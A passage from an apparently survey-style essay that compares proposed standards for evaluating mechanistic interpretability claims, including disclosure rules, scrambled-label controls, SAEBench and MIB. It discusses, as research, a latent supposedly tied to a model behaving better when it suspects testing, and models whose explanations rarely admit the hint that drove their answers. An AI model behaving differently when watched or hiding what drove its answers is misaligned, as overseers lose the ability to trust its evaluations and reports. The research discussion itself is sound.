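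The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder used each rating. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders agreed on 57 percent of papers, but kappa was only 0.26, which implies that they would have agreed on about 42 percent by chance. When another coder rated the 30 papers, kappa between those ratings and the settled ones was 0.08.

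The main difficulty was deciding whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, because papers should state their assumptions clearly enough for readers to find them. They may be right, but a vague coding rule or giving the coders only abstracts would also produce low agreement. Reviewers could easily check whether a paper has the proposed section on assumptions, but they might disagree about its quality as often as the coders did about disclosure.

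Agreement was better, though still moderate (kappa 0.43), on whether papers used validation scores in place of assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers did so, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. The stricter count included all six SAE papers but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching illusions have made researchers in that area more careful.

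### The disclosure rule applied to one latent

Lin and Liu want conferences to require five things of a paper:

1. Say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the identification strategy, meaning the kind of evidence that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the result would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
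5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

Anthropic's "fake or suspicious content" latent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes a good example. Suppose a paper claimed that this latent represents the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and that the suspicion restrains it from misbehaving. The abstract would call this a causal claim. The identification strategy would be to steer against the latent and compare the result with steering against random latents. The rest of the disclosure might look like this:

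| Assumption | Possible test | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The latent represents suspicion of a test, not of fraud | Compare its activity on records of real fraud and on staged scenarios with no fraud | Suppressing the latent affects behaviour, but perhaps because the model overlooks dishonesty |
| Steering changes the suspicion and little else | Steer with equally active latents that have nothing to do with tests | The misbehaviour may be a side effect of disturbing the model |
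| The latent is a unit the model uses, not a product of one dictionary | Retrain the SAE with other seeds and sizes, and steer with the closest latents | One direction affects behaviour, but it may not be a feature of the model |
| The latent captures most of the suspicion | Suppress it and check whether a probe can still detect suspicion | The experiment may understate how much the suspicion matters |

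The exercise separates what happened in the experiment from how the researchers interpret it. Even if every assumption failed, the model would still have behaved differently when someone steered against the latent.

A paper could follow the rule without running any of these tests, because it only has to state what would count against each assumption. Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for substance. Researchers can also avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language. That would be an improvement if they also gave up the causal conclusion, but many readers will take a word like "circuit" as a causal claim anyway.

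### Requiring a particular control

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard for claims that a model uses a particular piece of information. A paper can't meet this standard with words alone. The test case is whether a model draws on the real cause of its answer when it explains that answer. Small Qwen and Llama models received multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations mentioned the hint at most 6.4 percent of the time, but the models might still have used it internally when producing those explanations.

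In one experiment, researchers patched activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage. The measured output moved by 0.194 when the activations came from a run with the same hint, and by 0.189 when they came from a run with a different hint. About 97 percent of the effect therefore occurred whichever hint the activations came from. Without the different-hint comparison, the 0.194 shift could have been mistaken for evidence that the explanation uses the hint.

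The main experiment looked for directions that represent which option the hint named, then changed the activations along them. For comparison, Eftekharizadeh ran the same fitting procedure with the hint labels scrambled, so that the resulting directions carried no information about the real hint. If θ is the effect of the real direction and θ₀ the effect of the scrambled one, the scrambled direction's share is

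*R* = |θ₀| / |θ|

To pass, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for *R* must be below 0.5, and the real effect must be distinguishable from zero. The scrambled effect must also be within 0.1 of zero, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the fitted directions explained about 95 percent of how the activations changed from one hint to another, and changing the activations along them had more effect than using random directions with similar geometry. These results would look like success by the usual standards, but the scrambled directions reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. None of the three main models passed. A fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, passed on one measure, but that result is hard to interpret because the real and scrambled directions changed the activations by different amounts.

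Eftekharizadeh set the thresholds before looking at the test data and treats a failure only as "not established", because the model might use the hint in some other way. Both are good rules. The limit of one half is still a judgement, and an *R* of 0.49 is hardly better evidence than 0.51. The control also requires labels to scramble. Researchers know which hint they put in a prompt, but they have no list of a released model's aims, and it is unclear what the scrambled version of a wish for approval would be.

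### Broader frameworks

Other proposals cover more of the research process. Hu and colleagues offer five principles, along with a warning that every result depends on how researchers measured it:

- Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a latent or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
- Separate information that is present from information the model uses.
- Separate a component's influence on behaviour from its role in the computation.
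- Work out how the components' roles depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same across models and training runs, and reconsider the unit in light of it.

Hu and colleagues support the advice about units with a finding from neuroscience. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding those that individually responded to it. Anyone who studied only the responsive neurons would have missed that the others also carried the information. Hu and colleagues don't want their principles used as a fixed checklist, and a single study may address only some of them.

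*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives many more formulas. It groups them under five headings: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, how stable the findings are, whether the identified components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. Researchers could measure the last by asking people to predict what a model will do, with and without the explanation. They would report all five, along with baselines and failures, and a strong method should do well on every one.

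That expectation can count against a correct explanation. Two of the causal measures are

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only the component intact) / (normal performance)

If a model has two interchangeable circuits for a task, a perfect description of one would score 1 on sufficiency and 0 on necessity. The necessity score of 0 would reflect redundancy in the model, like that between GPT-2's name mover heads and their backups.

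Another weakness of the framework is that researchers could improve their specificity score by checking for fewer side effects. The score divides a component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on some unrelated behaviours. If the effect is 3 on the target and 0.5 on each unrelated behaviour, the score is 0.75 with two unrelated behaviours and 0.375 with ten. The survey calls its framework a starting point and acknowledges that other metrics are possible, that thresholds may be arbitrary and that the full evaluation would be resource-intensive.

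Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To show why reproducibility isn't enough, they use the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that responds to doctors will look identical to one that responds to men, and repeating the experiment on similar data will keep confirming both descriptions. Researchers can tell which description is right only by testing cases where the predictions differ, such as a male nurse or a female doctor.

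Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their criteria:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base predictions on concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None meets all three. But falsifiability is a property of claims more than of methods. Bricken and colleagues' claim about their Arabic latent would have been weakened if ablating it had not harmed the model's predictions of Arabic, whereas a vague claim about the same latent might be compatible with any result. A "maybe" for SAEs as a whole doesn't show which kind of claim a particular paper makes.

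### Where the proposals conflict

| Proposal | What it judges | What researchers must do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | Causal claims in a paper | State the assumptions and what would undermine them | Leaving them out |
| Eftekharizadeh | Claims that a model uses certain information | Beat a control with scrambled labels | Missing a threshold set in advance |
| Hu and colleagues | A developing explanation | Test the unit, its use, its role, its organisation and its stability, and revise | No fixed point |
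| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | Methods and explanations | Report five kinds of measure, with baselines and failures | No fixed threshold |
| Lee and colleagues | Claims and the methods behind them | Make claims falsifiable, reproducible and predictive | Missing any of the three |

The proposals conflict most sharply over what to do after a failure. Hu and colleagues encourage researchers to reconsider the unit they are studying, so a team that fails to find a concept in single latents might next look for it in a subspace. Eftekharizadeh doesn't allow researchers to replace a method that has failed its final test, because a team that keeps trying new ones will eventually succeed by luck. Researchers could satisfy both by revising the explanation freely but testing each revision on new data. That would be easy for questions about GPT-2 but harder for an audit with only 100 test scenarios.

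The same paper can also fare differently under different proposals. Wang and colleagues' experiment separating a name from its position is the kind that Hu and colleagues recommend, but Lin and Liu give the Wang paper the lowest rating on the criterion of testing whether its claim is false.

Fazl Barez, an interpretability researcher at Oxford, co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside* and the papers by Lee and colleagues and Lan and colleagues. This overlap makes these proposals less independent than they look, but they still don't share one set of criteria.

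### Two benchmarks that researchers already use

Benchmarks have been more widely adopted than any of these proposals. SAEBench measures how well SAEs detect concepts, produce interpretable latents, reconstruct activations and keep different concepts apart. Chanin calls it the de facto standard. Other teams have adopted it. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), for example, uses it to compare a pruned SAE with a newly trained one.

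Karvonen and colleagues wanted SAEBench to give the same SAE the same score every time. Fixing the random seed achieves this but doesn't make the score precise, as Chanin showed by changing the seed. One test, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the latents that matter most to one probe, for example a probe for one profession, and checks whether probes for other professions still work. With 50 latents deleted, an SAE averaged 0.094. Two SAEs, each scored once, would have to differ by 0.083 for the gap to be reliable, which is almost as large as the average score.

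When Chanin trained the four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, the top-ranked variant on several scores changed with each seed. The average correlation between rankings from different scores was 0.44 when the SAEs differed greatly, but 0.08 among the four similar variants. The benchmark is therefore least dependable for choosing between similar designs, which researchers usually need a benchmark for.

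The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing that was added to SAEBench after its publication and uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five. With five latents per probe, it could detect a difference of 0.008. Users can evidently fix a benchmark once someone has measured its faults, but researchers who relied on the older scores may already have chosen the wrong design.

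The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), tests a wider range of methods. It has two tracks, which together cover four tasks and five models. In the first track, entrants submit circuits of various sizes, or scores for ranking components, and the benchmark measures how faithful the circuits are across those sizes. In the second, entrants submit a way of turning activations into features and say where in the model a certain concept lies. The benchmark then changes that feature and checks whether the output changes as expected. Distributed alignment search, which learns from labelled examples, did best on this second track, and SAE latents did no better than plain neurons.

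*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB, which also has a public leaderboard. For circuits, combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. For concepts, methods with non-linear components improved results substantially.

The improvement on concepts needs a further check, because Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores from flexible non-linear maps even on random networks. Organisers could run the leading entries on untrained copies of the models and compare the scores.

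Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on choices such as the kind of ablation. A shared benchmark makes scores comparable by having all entrants use the same choices, even if nobody has shown that those choices are right.

### What researchers have agreed on so far

The closest thing to a joint statement is the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, with almost 30 contributors. It treats a description of a component as a hypothesis and asks whether it predicts the network's behaviour. It lists several ways to find out:

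- Predict when the component will be active and what ablating it will do.
- Explain unusual failures, or construct an input that makes the network fail.
- Build a replacement part by hand, as Cammarata and others did for neurons that detect curves.
- Test the method on a small network whose workings are already known.
- Use the explanation to achieve a practical goal, preferably one where it beats other methods.

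The review's most demanding standard is a fair comparison with good baselines on real tasks that the researchers did not choose to suit their method. The review acknowledges that such comparisons are uncommon and that interpretability tools have not been consistently useful in them.

Researchers agree less on which networks everyone should study. Biologists can check one another's results because many of them work on the same species, such as the fruit fly. Sharkey and colleagues want an equivalent network that is cheap, open, representative of other models and available in several versions trained with different seeds, but they report no consensus on which to use. GPT-2 has often filled this role, though it meets only some of these conditions.

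The review is weaker evidence of consensus than its long author list suggests, because it says its views are a synthesis and don't necessarily reflect those of any individual author. It also gives no rule for how many of its tests a claim must pass, or for what to conclude when the tests give conflicting results.

Efforts to enforce standards are at an early stage. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a project that aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies. They propose a website where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticism of published papers at any time, since much of this is now scattered across forums and chat servers. The site would also trace which earlier results each claim depends on, so readers could see which claims are in doubt when an earlier result fails. Lin and Liu have asked the main machine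 learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, to add their rule to existing submission checklists, but so far this is only a request. Lan and colleagues know of no approach that the field both accepts and consistently enforces.

### The argument for waiting

A young field may settle on the wrong measure. In SAEBench, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation sometimes got worse as SAEs trained for longer. If conferences had required authors to improve those scores, they would have rewarded them for stopping training early. Standard test networks carry a similar risk. Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers who study only toy models may develop methods that fail on the systems that matter for safety.

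Lan and colleagues favour standards but take this danger seriously. They think it was good for the field to begin without fixed rules, and they want guidelines that set minimum requirements and stay open to revision. They also say that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tried and refined it, and that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

Their precedents come from fields that mostly standardised what researchers report or how they grade evidence. MIAME, a biology standard from 2001, specifies what a paper must disclose about experiments that measure many genes' activity at once. GRADE helps doctors rate how certain a body of medical evidence is. A mistaken disclosure rule only adds unneeded pages to papers, so it is less risky than a mistaken required score, which can affect which methods stay in use. Lin and Liu reply similarly to critics who call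 formal disclosure premature, saying that they only ask authors to state what their experiments already assume and don't prescribe any statistical method.

That reply is mostly convincing, but a disclosure form can still include theoretical assumptions. One of Lin and Liu's assumptions for SAEs is that the dictionary recovers the model's "true feature basis". A researcher who thinks that models have no such basis, and that many dictionaries describe the same subspace equally well, would not need that assumption and could not sensibly defend it. The form would have to let authors replace its assumptions with their own, which would make papers harder to compare.
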